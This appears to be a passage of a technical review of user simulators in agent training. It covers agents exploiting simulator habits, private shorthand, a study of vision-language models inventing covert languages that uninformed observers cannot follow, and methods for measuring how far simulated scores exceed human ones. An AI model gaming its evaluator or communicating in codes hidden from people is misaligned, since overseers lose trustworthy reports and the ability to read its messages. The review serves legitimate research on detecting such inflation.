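Lin and Tomlin support their argument with sample conversations from 2025. They don't measure how often simulated students understand an explanation that real students would not, so the size of the problem remains unclear.

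Their second post, *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025), proposes building human limits into the simulator. One option is to summarise earlier parts of the conversation or move them to a separate memory store, so the simulated user sometimes has to ask for details again. Another is a "belief update" function that tracks what the user understands after each message. They also suggest collecting richer human data, such as students' spoken accounts of their reasoning as they solve problems.

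A developer could add all of these before training and then freeze the simulator. A forgetful simulator would reduce the reward for "Still the third?" but wouldn't help with "80 back?", which a customer has to interpret rather than remember. Lin and Tomlin acknowledge that simulating ignorance is an open problem, because a prompt adds information without removing what the model has learned. They suggest editing the model's knowledge or training it on only part of the data.

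### Shorthand between models that never trained together

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models and people understand shorthand that a model invents. The study used a game in which a sender describes one of up to ten images and a receiver has to pick it out. The images were flags, photographs or computer-generated arrangements of simple objects. With ten images, random guessing succeeds 10% of the time.

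The players were existing vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They included OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 72-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family. The researchers prompted these models but did not train them further, either together or separately. Any conventions a sender and a receiver shared therefore came from the models' earlier training or from their prompts.

The researchers gave the sender one of three instructions: describe the image in ordinary language, invent a concise language for the set of images, or invent a covert language that the receiver could follow but an uninformed observer could not. GPT-4o's concise vocabulary for photographs included "Snowswoop". In its covert language, "Plo Rond Cen" described a flag with a light-blue background and yellow ovals in the centre.

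The concise language worked well for receivers that were told about it. With flag descriptions of about ten characters, GPT-4o agents succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 79% in ordinary language. Receivers that were not told the sender was using an invented language did about 10 to 15 points worse on flags and 30 to 40 points worse on the simple objects.

Fifteen people then played the receiver, choosing among ten made-up flags. Neither they nor the models in this comparison had seen the invented language. The sender was always GPT-4o.

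| Sender's instruction | GPT-4o as receiver | Average of four models | People | GPT-4o minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language, five words | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Concise language, one word | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Covert language, five words | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Without training, GPT-4o understood another copy's invented one-word descriptions more often than people did, by 28 percentage points. Some of that lead comes from being better at the game, since GPT-4o also led by 12 points in ordinary language, but the lead more than doubled with the invented words. The paper gives no error margins for the human scores, which may be imprecise because there were only 15 participants.

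The other three models averaged about 40% on the concise descriptions, slightly below people. How much better than people a simulator understands the agent may therefore depend on how closely the two models are related. A test of the covert languages supports this. The receiver invented its own language for the same images without seeing the sender's, then had to interpret the sender's description. When Qwen described photographs, a Qwen receiver picked the right one 42% of the time and GPT-4o 17%, although GPT-4o was better at the game in ordinary language.

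Carmeli and colleagues conclude that similar models can independently develop codes that outsiders find unintelligible. This conclusion is too strong for GPT-4o's covert descriptions of flags, which people still understood about three times as often as chance. The result is still a reason for caution when an agent and its simulator come from the same family. For instance, Suh and colleagues trained assistants built on small Qwen2.5 models with simulators built on larger ones. Such an assistant and simulator could start with some shared shorthand, and freezing the simulator would preserve its ability to use and interpret that shorthand.

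Whether an agent would start using such shorthand during training is a separate question. When told to use ordinary language in a single word, GPT-4o invented a word for 46% of the flags. With a limit of two words, it invented almost none. A model may need strong pressure to be brief before it abandons ordinary vocabulary. However, this measure counts only new words, so it would miss shorthand made of familiar words, such as "80 back?"

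### The same simulator at two temperatures

An agent can also learn to exploit a frozen simulator's habits. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LOGIGEN* by changing only how predictable the simulator was. LOGIGEN generates customer service tasks in which the agent has to bring a database into the correct final state. The researchers trained an agent based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on some of these tasks, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user.

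They trained one agent with the simulator at a temperature of 0.1 and another at 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, the probability of picking it is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two candidates and their scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1.0, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. At 0.1, it does so more than 99.99% of the time. The simulator's weights and instructions were the same in both runs, but at 0.1 it would respond to a given message in nearly the same way every time.

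The agent trained at 0.1 earned higher rewards and improved faster. Zeng and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent had found and exploited response patterns specific to that simulator. The reward curve alone is weak evidence for this, because a predictable user may be easier to serve even for an agent that has learned only legitimate skills.

When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the user instead of the training simulator, DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent trained at 0.1 improved at first and then got worse. On retail tasks, its score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 stayed stable or kept improving, and it eventually overtook the other. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, the agent trained at 0.1 kept its high scores throughout, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would have chosen the wrong agent.

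The paper's examples of exploited behaviour are ways of prompting the simulator that draw out extra hints or more favourable replies, and it does not identify these as shorthand. A simulated customer has its whole task description in its prompt, so an agent might learn a question that gets it to recite the rest of it. Similarly, Lin and Tomlin complain that a simulated patient volunteers every symptom in its prompt, while real patients forget some or hold them back. A person could understand the agent's question but wouldn't answer it as helpfully.

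Even the hints are an interpretation of the curves, because Zeng and colleagues show no conversations in which the agent extracts one. The agent may instead have become so used to DeepSeek-V3.2's writing that it misunderstood GPT-4.1. Reading the failed conversations could help settle this. If GPT-4.1 misinterpreted the agent's questions, the agent had learned unclear phrasing. If GPT-4.1 answered sensibly and the agent then did the wrong thing, the agent had overfitted to DeepSeek-V3.2's wording.

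The experiment had no human participants, so the drop with GPT-4.1 is evidence of poor transfer between simulators, not a measurement of inflation. The account also contains no mention of repeat runs. The experiment does show that training with a frozen model can lead to very different outcomes, since both agents trained with the same one.

For the same reason, the paper's main benchmark result warrants some caution. Its best agent had a 79.5% success rate on τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, up from 62.7% before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and testing. Training used a temperature of 1.0, which the experiment suggests is safer, but some of the 16.8-point gain could still be specific to that simulator.

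Zeng and colleagues treat a higher temperature as only a first step, and suggest also using several different models as simulators, more varied personas and imperfect user behaviour. A higher temperature varies the replies around the model's usual behaviour. If the model interprets "80 back?" correctly in nearly every sampled reply, raising the temperature changes the wording of its acceptance but not its interpretation of the question.

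### A frozen simulator trained on human conversations

The best argument for freezing a simulated user relies on a more realistic simulator. Phan and colleagues built one, MIMESIS, from Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They first trained it to predict the human's next message in existing conversations with AI assistants, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections.

Transcripts record what people wrote but not why, so the next stage used 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported their reasons for sending a message and their reactions to the assistant's replies. MIMESIS learned to write such reasons and reactions as a private thought before each message. The agent sees only the message.

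The researchers also used GPT-5.6 to identify 13 kinds of difficult behaviour in these conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard that the user had never stated. Others included adding requirements after the agent had made progress and refusing to answer a clarifying question. Reinforcement learning then rewarded MIMESIS for showing these behaviours in customer support conversations, alongside 23 other simulation tasks. For each behaviour, the reward was

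r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5.0,

where e scores whether the behaviour appeared, p whether it came at a suitable point, n whether it seemed natural, and c whether it fitted the facts of the scenario. The researchers halved the reward if MIMESIS described the behaviour instead of acting it out. GPT-5.5 served as the judge, so a language model decided what counted as natural for a person.

This training made MIMESIS a better stand-in for people on τ-bench. The researchers grouped tasks by difficulty and compared a fixed agent's success with real and simulated users in each group. The average difference was about 7 percentage points when the 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS simulated the users and 19 when GPT-5.5 did. But that agent had not trained with MIMESIS. In the picture game of 2020, the fixed listener predicted human success less accurately once it supplied the reward, and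 MIMESIS could also become less accurate if agents trained with it.

None of the 13 behaviours involves misunderstanding the agent. They make the simulated user harder to please or to get information from, but a user who withholds a preference may still understand every message. The human conversations used earlier in training probably include some misunderstandings, and MIMESIS may have learned from those, but Phan and colleagues do not test whether it misreads unclear messages as often as people do.

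### Results with nine other simulators

Phan and colleagues froze the 9-billion-parameter simulator and trained an agent with it. They trained a second agent in the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user, and a third using MIMESIS with an added method called coaching. They then tested the agents in eight environments, three of which were absent from training, with nine user models that had not been used to train any of the agents. These are the average scores.

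| Models playing the user in the test | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | With coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general-purpose models | 26.0 | 29.4 | 30.8 |
| Four purpose-built simulators | 26.2 | 29.7 | 31.4 |
| All nine | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher than the agent trained with GPT-5.5 across the nine simulated users. The average gain was about 3.4 points both with general-purpose models and with models built to simulate users, so the agent had not just adapted to the style of purpose-built simulators. Even with GPT-5.6, a close relative of GPT-5.5, as the simulated user, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored 31.1, compared with 26.9 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5.

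In coaching, another model, the coach, reads what the simulated user privately thought and said next after each conversation is over, and writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gives more weight to the words in the agent's original reply that are more likely given the note. This could discourage unclear wording if the simulator's thoughts show confusion, but if the simulator understands "80 back?" immediately, there is no confusion for the coach to report.

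The nine models are a good test for habits that work only on MIMESIS. An agent that relied on a private convention with its training partner, or on a quirk specific to that partner, would tend to lose its advantage with the others. But like the swapped booking simulators, they can't rule out habits that work on all of them and not on people. Suppose people succeed with an agent at rate h, and simulator k gives a success rate of

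sₖ = h + b + eₖ,

where b is an error that all the simulators share and eₖ is specific to one of them. Averaging over nine simulators reduces the effect of the specific errors but leaves b untouched. If all nine decode "80 back?" as often as the simulator frozen at 0.90, they will agree closely with each other and still be wrong by 35 points.

Shared errors are plausible because all nine are language models, which can draw on the whole conversation in their context. Some also have related training data. Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS with conversation data from the project that produced Osim-8B, one of the four purpose-built simulators.

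### Where people and unseen simulators disagree

Suh and colleagues trained assistants with frozen simulators, then tested them with people and with a simulator the assistants had not seen in training. One training simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model after training on what people had written to chatbots. In the human test, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing with two anonymous assistants for at least five turns and chose the better response each time.

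The assistant trained with the human-based simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original, untrained assistant (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%). The one trained with the prompted simulator won 50.6% (46.5% to 54.9%), so people showed no clear preference for it over the original. Training with a frozen simulator can therefore produce an assistant that people prefer, but the result depends on the simulator.

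Assistants trained with larger prompted simulators showed no statistically significant improvement on a separate benchmark of real user requests. Increasing the simulator's size from 14 to 32 billion parameters did help when it had been trained on human messages. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger prompted model writes more fluently without becoming more representative of people.

The unseen simulator, which had learned from a later set of human conversations, ranked the two trained assistants in the same order as people did. On a 100-point scale, the original assistant scored 61.1 with this simulator, the one trained with the prompted simulator 73.0, and the one trained with the human-based simulator 82.8. The assistant trained with the prompted simulator therefore scored almost 12 points above the original, although people barely distinguished between the two.

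The comparison is rough. People chose between responses on writing tasks, while model judges scored whole conversations on a wider range of subjects. The same judges also appear to have supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have adapted to them as well as to the simulator. Neither test measured task completion, so the difference isn't inflation as defined here. Still, it suggests that a gain with an unseen simulator may not mean a similarly large gain with people.

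The same caution applies to MIMESIS, since Phan and colleagues tested their trained agents with other models rather than with people. They also compared two frozen simulators, so the 3.4-point gain is evidence for choosing a more realistic simulator, not for freezing one. Freezing kept MIMESIS from learning new conventions from the agent, but it did not correct any tendency to understand more than people do or stop the agent from exploiting the simulator's remaining faults.

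## Simulators updated during language-model agent training

Two systems published in 2026 change the simulated user while a language-model agent learns from it. Yu and colleagues train several simulators together with the agent, and Cai and colleagues have a coding agent edit the simulator in *EAU*. Both groups report better results than with an unchanged simulator. They mainly aimed to correct other faults of fixed simulators, but their methods also affect whether an agent's shorthand can become established.

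### Simulator collapse

Yu and colleagues start from mode collapse, a language model's tendency to give the same few replies when many would be plausible. When such a model plays the user, the agent overfits to the model's dominant response and does poorly with other simulators and real users. They call this problem simulator collapse.

Mode collapse could also make shorthand score higher than full sentences. Suppose a simulator gives a 55% probability to the correct reading of "80 back?", which matches how often people understand it. If the simulator always replies according to its most likely reading, it will use the correct one every time. The agent would then score 1.00 for the shorthand and 0.85 for the full sentence, even though the simulator's 55% estimate was right.

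Verbalized Sampling, one of the two remedies, changes how the simulator chooses a reply without changing its weights. The model lists possible replies with their probabilities, and the program draws one. In the refund example, an accurate list would include replies from customers who think they have to pay £80 back, so the shorthand would succeed only 55% of the time. This should work better than raising the temperature, provided the model includes some misreadings.

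The other remedy, Co-Training, updates the agent and a population of simulators together. The tests covered persuading people to donate to charity (Persuasion for Good), customer service (τ²-bench) and collaborative programming (CooperBench). Compared with training on a single simulator, Verbalized Sampling improved success with held-out simulators by up to 9%, and Co-Training by up to 14%. Yu and colleagues also report a "similar gain" with real users.

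The human result is the best evidence so far that updating simulators during training need not produce an agent that only the simulators understand. If one agent beats another by the same amount with people as with held-out simulators, those simulators inflate its score no more than they inflate the other agent's. But its score could be inflated just as much as that of the other agent, which had overfitted to one simulator. The paper's abstract does not give the simulators' reward, the size of the population or the number of people in the study, or mention any check on whether people understood the agent's messages.

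The comparison also can't separate the effect of adding simulators from the effect of updating them, because Co-Training does both. Testing a population of frozen simulators would separate the two. The gain from Verbalized Sampling suggests that variety helps even without updates. But subtracting the maximum of 9 from the maximum of 14 wouldn't isolate the benefit of updating, because the two figures may come from different benchmarks.

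Gains of this size can be hard to tell from noise. *Not Every User Says It All* describes training the same small model with two simulators of different sizes. After four epochs, each version did better with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but both differences were within the variation between repeated tests, and the researchers had trained each version only once. Held-out simulators can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. When Phan and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 as the user in a persuasion task, it refused the role, and those conversations scored zero.

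### A simulated user made of rules and a language model

Cai and colleagues use a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 in most runs, that can change the simulated user, the rewards, the turn limit and some training settings during a run. It can also stop a run and apply what it found to the next one.

The simulated user has two parts. One is a set of explicit rules that parse the agent's message and determine the reply, for example which fact to reveal. The other is a language model, initially an eight-billion-parameter one trained for role play. A mixing rate ε controls which part plays the user:

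user = rules with probability ε, language model with probability 1 − ε.

The rules control exactly what the agent finds out and when, while the language model supplies more natural conversation.

Rules that don't recognise a private convention could block it. Suppose ε is 0.5, the rules never recognise "80 back?" and the language model interprets it correctly 98% of the time. The phrase succeeds in 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 49% of conversations, far below the 85% it needs to beat the full sentence. But rules that only check for "80" and "back" would accept it every time, even if a customer wouldn't understand it.

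Each edit must pass what the paper calls a bounded integrity gate before it takes effect. For the documented settings, edits must stay within a permitted range, and an edit that makes the task harder also requires a recent training success rate of at least 80%. This rule blocked four proposed changes to the turn limit. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the checks do not establish whether an edit will help. The checks also do not test whether the simulator still responds as a person would.

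### Edits that made the simulated user too helpful

The paper records edits from two runs on ColBench, where the agent writes a Python function from an incomplete description. The agent has to get the missing details by asking a simulated user, who can see a finished reference version. Several edits had unwanted effects.

| Edit | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal three facts per reply instead of one | Long replies disclosed the reference solution | Reversed |
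| Volunteer information more often | Success rose, but the agent's question rate fell from 40% to 26% | Reversed |
| Vary the threshold for matching | No effect larger than the noise | Inconclusive |
| Cut the turn limit from 10 to 6 | The pass rate fell by 24.6 points | Reversed |

The second edit made the simulator more accommodating during training. Success rose because the simulated user offered more information unprompted, and the agent asked fewer questions. With a real user who volunteers less, the agent would need to ask those questions. The rise in success alone would have been a reason to keep the edit, and the coding agent reversed it only because it also checked how often the agent asked questions.

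The matching threshold may be more directly relevant to shorthand. Judging by its name, it sets how closely a question has to match a fact before the rules reveal it, so a low threshold would let vague questions succeed. Changing it from 0.9 to 0.6, then to 0.35, then back to 0.9 had no clear effect, but the measurements had about 23 points of noise, so a large effect could have gone unnoticed.

The coding agent could have changed the mixing rate, but it stayed at 0.5 throughout both runs. The agent's success rate differed by 29 points between the rules and the language model, so using only the easier of the two instead of an even mixture would have raised average success by about 14.5 points without any improvement in the agent.

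### Higher scores, but no human test

Cai and colleagues tested the agents with GPT-4o-mini as the user, which had not played that role in the default training set-up. They also withheld the test results from the coding agent so that it couldn't tune the training to the test simulator. A four-billion-parameter agent had a success rate of 60.0% on ColBench, compared with 43.9% for the strongest earlier method, InfoPO. The gain is 16.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 36.7%.

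The overall score, which also covers other interactive tasks, rose 15.0%, from 0.545 to 0.627. With a seven-billion-parameter agent, the paper reports a gain of 14.7%, although the gain calculated from the overall scores in its table, 0.544 and 0.615, is 13.1%. On τ²-bench, the average was 21.5, compared with 18.5 for standard reinforcement learning and 18.0 for InfoPO, but InfoPO did better on the retail tasks.

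Little of this gain can be credited to the simulator updates. Combining rules with a language model, without the coding agent, raised ColBench success only from 20.0% to 21.3%, well within the variation between tests. A coding agent without the rule-based user or detailed instructions for intervening reached 20.7%. Most of the full system's gain therefore came from parts whose effects the experiment did not separate. The full system also repaired faults unrelated to the simulator's language, including a question counter that had left 41% of conversations stuck.

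The paper's ethics statement says the study recruited no human participants and warns against treating its results as evidence of reliable behaviour with real users. The agents' good results with GPT-4o-mini make it less likely that they depend on habits specific to the edited simulator, but it is still unknown how much their simulated scores overstate their performance with real users.

### What the simulator is rewarded for

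Rewarding the simulator for task success is the most direct way to create a private convention. Liao and colleagues compared different rewards using GPT-3.5, although the model played both sides of their negotiation game. They measured how often games ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, meaning that no other split would have given one player more without giving the other less. When each player earned only its own points, the trained model reached such deals in 46.0% of games with a copy of itself and 49.0% with people. When both players earned the combined score, the rates were 89.6% with its copy and 38.0% with people.

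The shared reward therefore produced a large gap between games with the copy and games with people, which didn't appear when players earned their own points. Failed negotiations explain only part of the gap. Among cooperative games that ended in a deal, about 98% of deals with the copy were Pareto-optimal, compared with 59% of deals with people. The result shows that training on a shared reward transferred poorly to play with people. It doesn't show that the model had invented a shorthand, because people may have found the best split less reliably than the model did.

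A simulator can instead earn its reward by resembling people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had a language model compare each simulated reply with the one that the real user wrote. The judge gives a score g from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be the human one, to 7, if the simulated reply does. The reward is

r = (min(g, 5) − 1) / 6.

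The cap at 5 exists because simulators in early experiments learned to seem more human than the real users. In a test, 360 participants mistook the simulated reply for the real one 57% of the time in chat conversations and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

This simulator learned from recorded human conversations, not alongside an agent. Using the same reward during agent training would require collecting people's replies to the current agent. Even then, the reward might not correct a simulator that understands the agent better than people do. "Yes, to my card, please" is a plausible human reply to "80 back?", so a judge has little reason to mark it down. A simulator that gave this reply every time could score well while 45% of people misread the question. To catch this, the judge would have to compare many simulated replies to the same message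 with many human ones.

*DIAL* (2025) applies a similar idea to mental health support conversations, updating the simulator against a second model that tries to tell simulated sessions from real ones. The resulting simulator predicted real performance well, but *DIAL* leaves training agents with it to future work.

Rewarding the simulator for exposing weaknesses would seem to work against a convention. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained a simulator to write tasks that the agent solves about half the time. Its reward is

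R = exp(−β × (s − 0.5)²),

where s is the share of tasks the agent solved and β controls how quickly the reward falls away from 50%. They show that, under some assumptions, the agent's learning signal is roughly proportional to s × (1 − s), which is highest at 50% and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails.

Guo and colleagues' simulator writes tasks and doesn't interpret the agent's wording. If a simulated customer were also rewarded for keeping the agent's success rate near 50%, understanding "80 back?" 98% of the time would make the agent too successful and lower the customer's reward. But the customer could bring success back to 50% by making harder requests, and still understand the phrase. It could also misread the full sentence half the time, even though 95% of people understand it. Guo and colleagues also exclude batches from simulator updates when success is more than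 10 points from the target, so a 98% success rate would not trigger a correction.

### Why several partners slow a convention down

*One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* makes a recent version of an older argument. *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* argues that people keep to a common language because a private one for each acquaintance would be very inefficient. The researchers tested this by training bots on a picture-guessing game, pairing one answerer at random with one of three questioners, or one questioner with one of three answerers. Human judges, who read the dialogue but didn't play the game, found it more relevant and coherent than dialogue from a single trained pair. The bots still did well at the game.

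In the refund example, suppose the agent talks equally often to ten simulators that each understand the shorthand 60% of the time. If one of them learns to understand it 98% of the time, the average only rises to 63.8%, and the full sentence still earns more reward. The shorthand doesn't earn more than the full sentence until seven of the ten simulators have learned it.

Each simulator is also trained on fewer conversations. At the learning speed assumed for the resets, a single simulator that saw the shorthand in every conversation would pass 85% after 66 updates. If each conversation updates only the simulator that took part, ten simulators would need about 660 updates in total. During that time the shorthand earns less reward than the full sentence, so the agent may stop using it before enough simulators learn it.

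This makes a private convention harder to establish but doesn't rule it out. All ten simulators learn from the same agent, which keeps using the same phrase with the same meaning, so they can converge on that meaning without communicating with each other. If the agent uses the phrase for long enough, all ten will understand it 98% of the time, while people still understand it 55% of the time. Updating every simulator on all of the agent's conversations would remove even this delay.

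A population also offers less protection when its members start alike. In the 2018 game, all the questioners or answerers began with the same weights. Ten copies of a simulator that already understands the shorthand 90% of the time would reward it from the start. Simulators trained on different data should offer more protection, as the 30 frozen listeners did in the coloured-shapes game.

Keeping part of the population frozen would also help. Let f be the share of conversations with a simulator frozen at 0.60, and suppose the others have all reached 0.98. The shorthand earns less than the full sentence as long as

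0.60 × f + 0.98 × (1 − f) < 0.85,

which holds when f is above about 0.34. However well the trainable simulators learn the phrase, the agent then has no lasting reason to use it. This depends on the frozen simulator finding the phrase about as confusing as people do.

### How human data can limit the updates

In one experiment, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 300 games between people and another on a similar number of games played by GPT-4, then trained each through self-play with a copy of itself. In the third round, the model that started from GPT-4's games fell from 5.8 to 3.6 points with people, but only from 5.8 to 5.6 with its copy. The model that started from human games fell from 5.7 to 5.5 with people. Starting from human language may have kept the second model easier to negotiate with, but the paper gives no error margins for these scores, and one bad round could account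 for the difference.

Another option is to penalise the simulator for moving too far from its initial version, as Guo and colleagues do with a KL term. In the image-picking game, a KL term on the speaker didn't stop a normal sentence from taking on a private meaning. On the simulator, it can, because a new interpretation changes the replies. Suppose the penalty counts only whether the simulator reads "80 back?" correctly, and let w be its weight. If the simulator earns 1 for each correct reading, its understanding p settles where

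p / (1 − p) = (0.60 / 0.40) × exp(1 / w).

With w = 0.1, p ends up close to 1, so the penalty has little effect. With w = 1, p stops at about 0.80, and the shorthand never earns more than the full sentence. Keeping p below 0.85 requires w above about 0.75, but a penalty that strong would also slow useful corrections.

The penalty also preserves the initial simulator's errors. If p started at 0.90, the KL term would keep it near 0.90 even if the updates were meant to make the simulator more realistic.

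## How to measure the inflation

After joint training, a team can measure the inflation by testing the agent on the same tasks with three kinds of user: the trained simulator, a copy of the simulator from before that training, and people. The inflation is how much better the agent does with the trained simulator than with people. Comparing its results with the trained simulator and the earlier copy helps to show how much of the inflation comes from what the simulator learned.

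### Splitting the inflation

Let S be the agent's success with the trained simulator, C its success with the copy, and H its success with people. Then

S − H = (S − C) + (C − H).

S − C estimates the inflation from co-adaptation, because the two simulators differ only in what joint training changed. C − H is the original simulator's error on the new agent, including the effect of any weakness the agent has learned to exploit. With a frozen simulator, S equals C, so all of the inflation is in C − H.

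The measurement needs some preparation before training starts:

1. Save the starting agent, along with the simulator's weights, instructions and sampling settings. Set aside test tasks that training will never use.
2. Measure the starting agent's success on those tasks with the simulator and with people.
3. During training, regularly test the agent with both the current simulator and the saved copy. Never use the copy's scores as a reward. Don't use them to choose the best version of the agent either, because that also selects for the copy's mistakes.
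4. After training, test the final agent with the trained simulator, the copy and people who have never used it. Keep the tasks, turn limit and success check the same for all three.

Suppose a team gets these results:

| Agent | Trained simulator | Untouched copy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Final agent | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The final agent's inflation is 0.88 − 0.70 = 0.18, of which 0.08 comes from co-adaptation and 0.10 from the original simulator's error. Inflation was already 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06 before training, so training added 0.12. Co-adaptation accounts for 0.08 of this increase. The other 0.04 arose because the original simulator overestimates the final agent by 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the starting agent.

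The relevant figure for joint training is the 0.12 growth in the gap between success with the simulator and success with people. Training raised people's success rate by 0.10, but it raised the success rate with the simulator by 0.22, from 0.66 to 0.88.

### The gap before training

Real simulators can start with a much larger gap. Zhou and colleagues measured it on τ-bench by changing only the user, with the same agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the same 165 airline and retail tasks. Their 451 participants played the customer in 495 conversations, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators. With the easiest of these, it succeeded 77.8% of the time, an inflation of 14.2 percentage points. If the human conversations are independent, the human rate has a standard error of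 about 2.2 points, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The untrained simulators made the agent's job easier without decoding any shorthand. In one task, where a customer wants to return an air purifier, the simulated customer answered the agent's questions in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the human customer sent fragments, such as a name and postcode, and took eight turns.

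Two features of the study may have affected the human rate. The chat interface showed participants some of the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could have helped them understand unclear messages. The researchers also kept only conversations that GPT-5 judged to be responsible role play. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. A team measuring inflation should show testers only what real users will see, and should set its exclusion rules in advance so that it doesn't discard the confused users it needs to count.

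The starting gap depends heavily on the simulator. All four models in the study that had been fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour produced success rates below the human one. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of them, UserLM-8B, which was trained on the human side of chatbot conversations. When it replaced a prompted GPT-4o as the user in coding and maths conversations, the assistant's success fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. But a lower score isn't necessarily more realistic. On τ-bench, UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned models' low success rates to difficulty following complex instructions.

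The human rate also depends on who does the testing. Seshadri and colleagues found that the same agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a team recruited from different populations before and after training, it could mistake a change in testers for a change in inflation.

A simulator that behaves realistically may still predict success with real users poorly, so a team that chooses one may still need a human baseline. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) treats realistic behaviour and accurate prediction of success as separate goals. For prediction, the difference between success with simulated and real users must stay within a chosen tolerance. Bernard and Balog ranked simulators on both goals,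 and the two rankings were negatively correlated in 6 of 10 comparisons. This is weak evidence, because each comparison covered only four simulators and the success labels came from a formula instead of people's judgments.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar mismatch with human data. They instructed a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, for example by revealing information gradually and pushing back after errors. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among humans, but the simulator became worse at predicting the agent's success.

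### When the split misleads

The copy can fail on phrasing that people understand. Suppose the final agent scores 0.88 with the trained simulator (S), 0.60 with the copy (C) and 0.85 with people (H). The co-adaptation estimate, S − C, is then 0.28, although the total inflation, S − H, is only 0.03. This could happen if joint training repaired a fault that the copy still has, such as the booking simulators' failure to answer many of the agent's questions. A large negative C − H, here −0.25, is a sign that S − C includes useful learning, but a team can't calculate C − H without the human test.

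S − C can also be large if the trained simulator is easier for every agent, perhaps because it asks better questions. To check this, the team can pair the starting agent with the trained simulator. In the invented results, switching to the trained simulator raises the starting agent's score by 0.03 and the final agent's by 0.08, so only 0.05 is specific to the pair that trained together. The same subtraction left 4.9 points in Liu, Ou and colleagues' booking experiment. Even this remainder may reflect familiarity with the simulator's habits rather than a private convention.

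Because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, both Seshadri and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues group tasks by difficulty and calculate

calibration error = Σ w_b × |simulated success in group b − human success in group b|,

where w_b is group b's share of the tasks or conversations. Because the formula uses absolute differences, an overestimate on one group can't cancel an underestimate on another. The result is never exactly zero, even for a perfect simulator, because human results vary too. When Zhou and colleagues compared their groups of participants with each other, the error was 0.081. GPT-4o's error of 0.096 was therefore close to the best that a simulator could achieve in this test.

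The success check can also distort the measurement. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. If a team used the automatic check for simulated users and participants' own judgments for real users, this disagreement would show up as inflation. The team should use the same check for both and report participants' judgments separately.

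### Testing with other simulators

Human tests are expensive, so a team might look for warning signs by testing the agent with simulators it was not trained with. Shi and colleagues did this in 2019 with restaurant-booking agents. They built six simulators, three that followed handwritten rules to decide what to do next and three that had learned from human conversations. They trained an agent with each simulator and tested every agent with all six. Each agent also talked to 100 people, who reported whether it had solved their problem, with a partial solution counting as half. The third column averages each agent's results with the five simulators it had not trained with.

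| Simulator used in training | Same simulator | Other five simulators | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, template sentences | 98.3% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 92.5% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 98.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Learned, template sentences | 97.8% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 96.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
| Learned, end to end | 79.8% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

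The agent that did best with people came fifth with its own simulator but first with the other five. The agent that did worst with people also came last with the held-out simulators. But for the three agents trained with learned simulators, the held-out scores were 21 to 32 points lower than the scores with people. One of these agents succeeded in 23% to 36% of conversations with the rule-based simulators, although it scored 78.1% with people.

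Shorthand did not cause these failures, because all six agents used the same sentence templates written by people. Shi and colleagues explain that the learned simulators rarely made certain requests, such as asking for another option, so the agents trained with them had little practice handling those requests. A drop with a new simulator can therefore come from differences in its behavior, even if it understands every message. The team has to read the failed conversations to tell whether shorthand or the simulator's behavior caused the drop.

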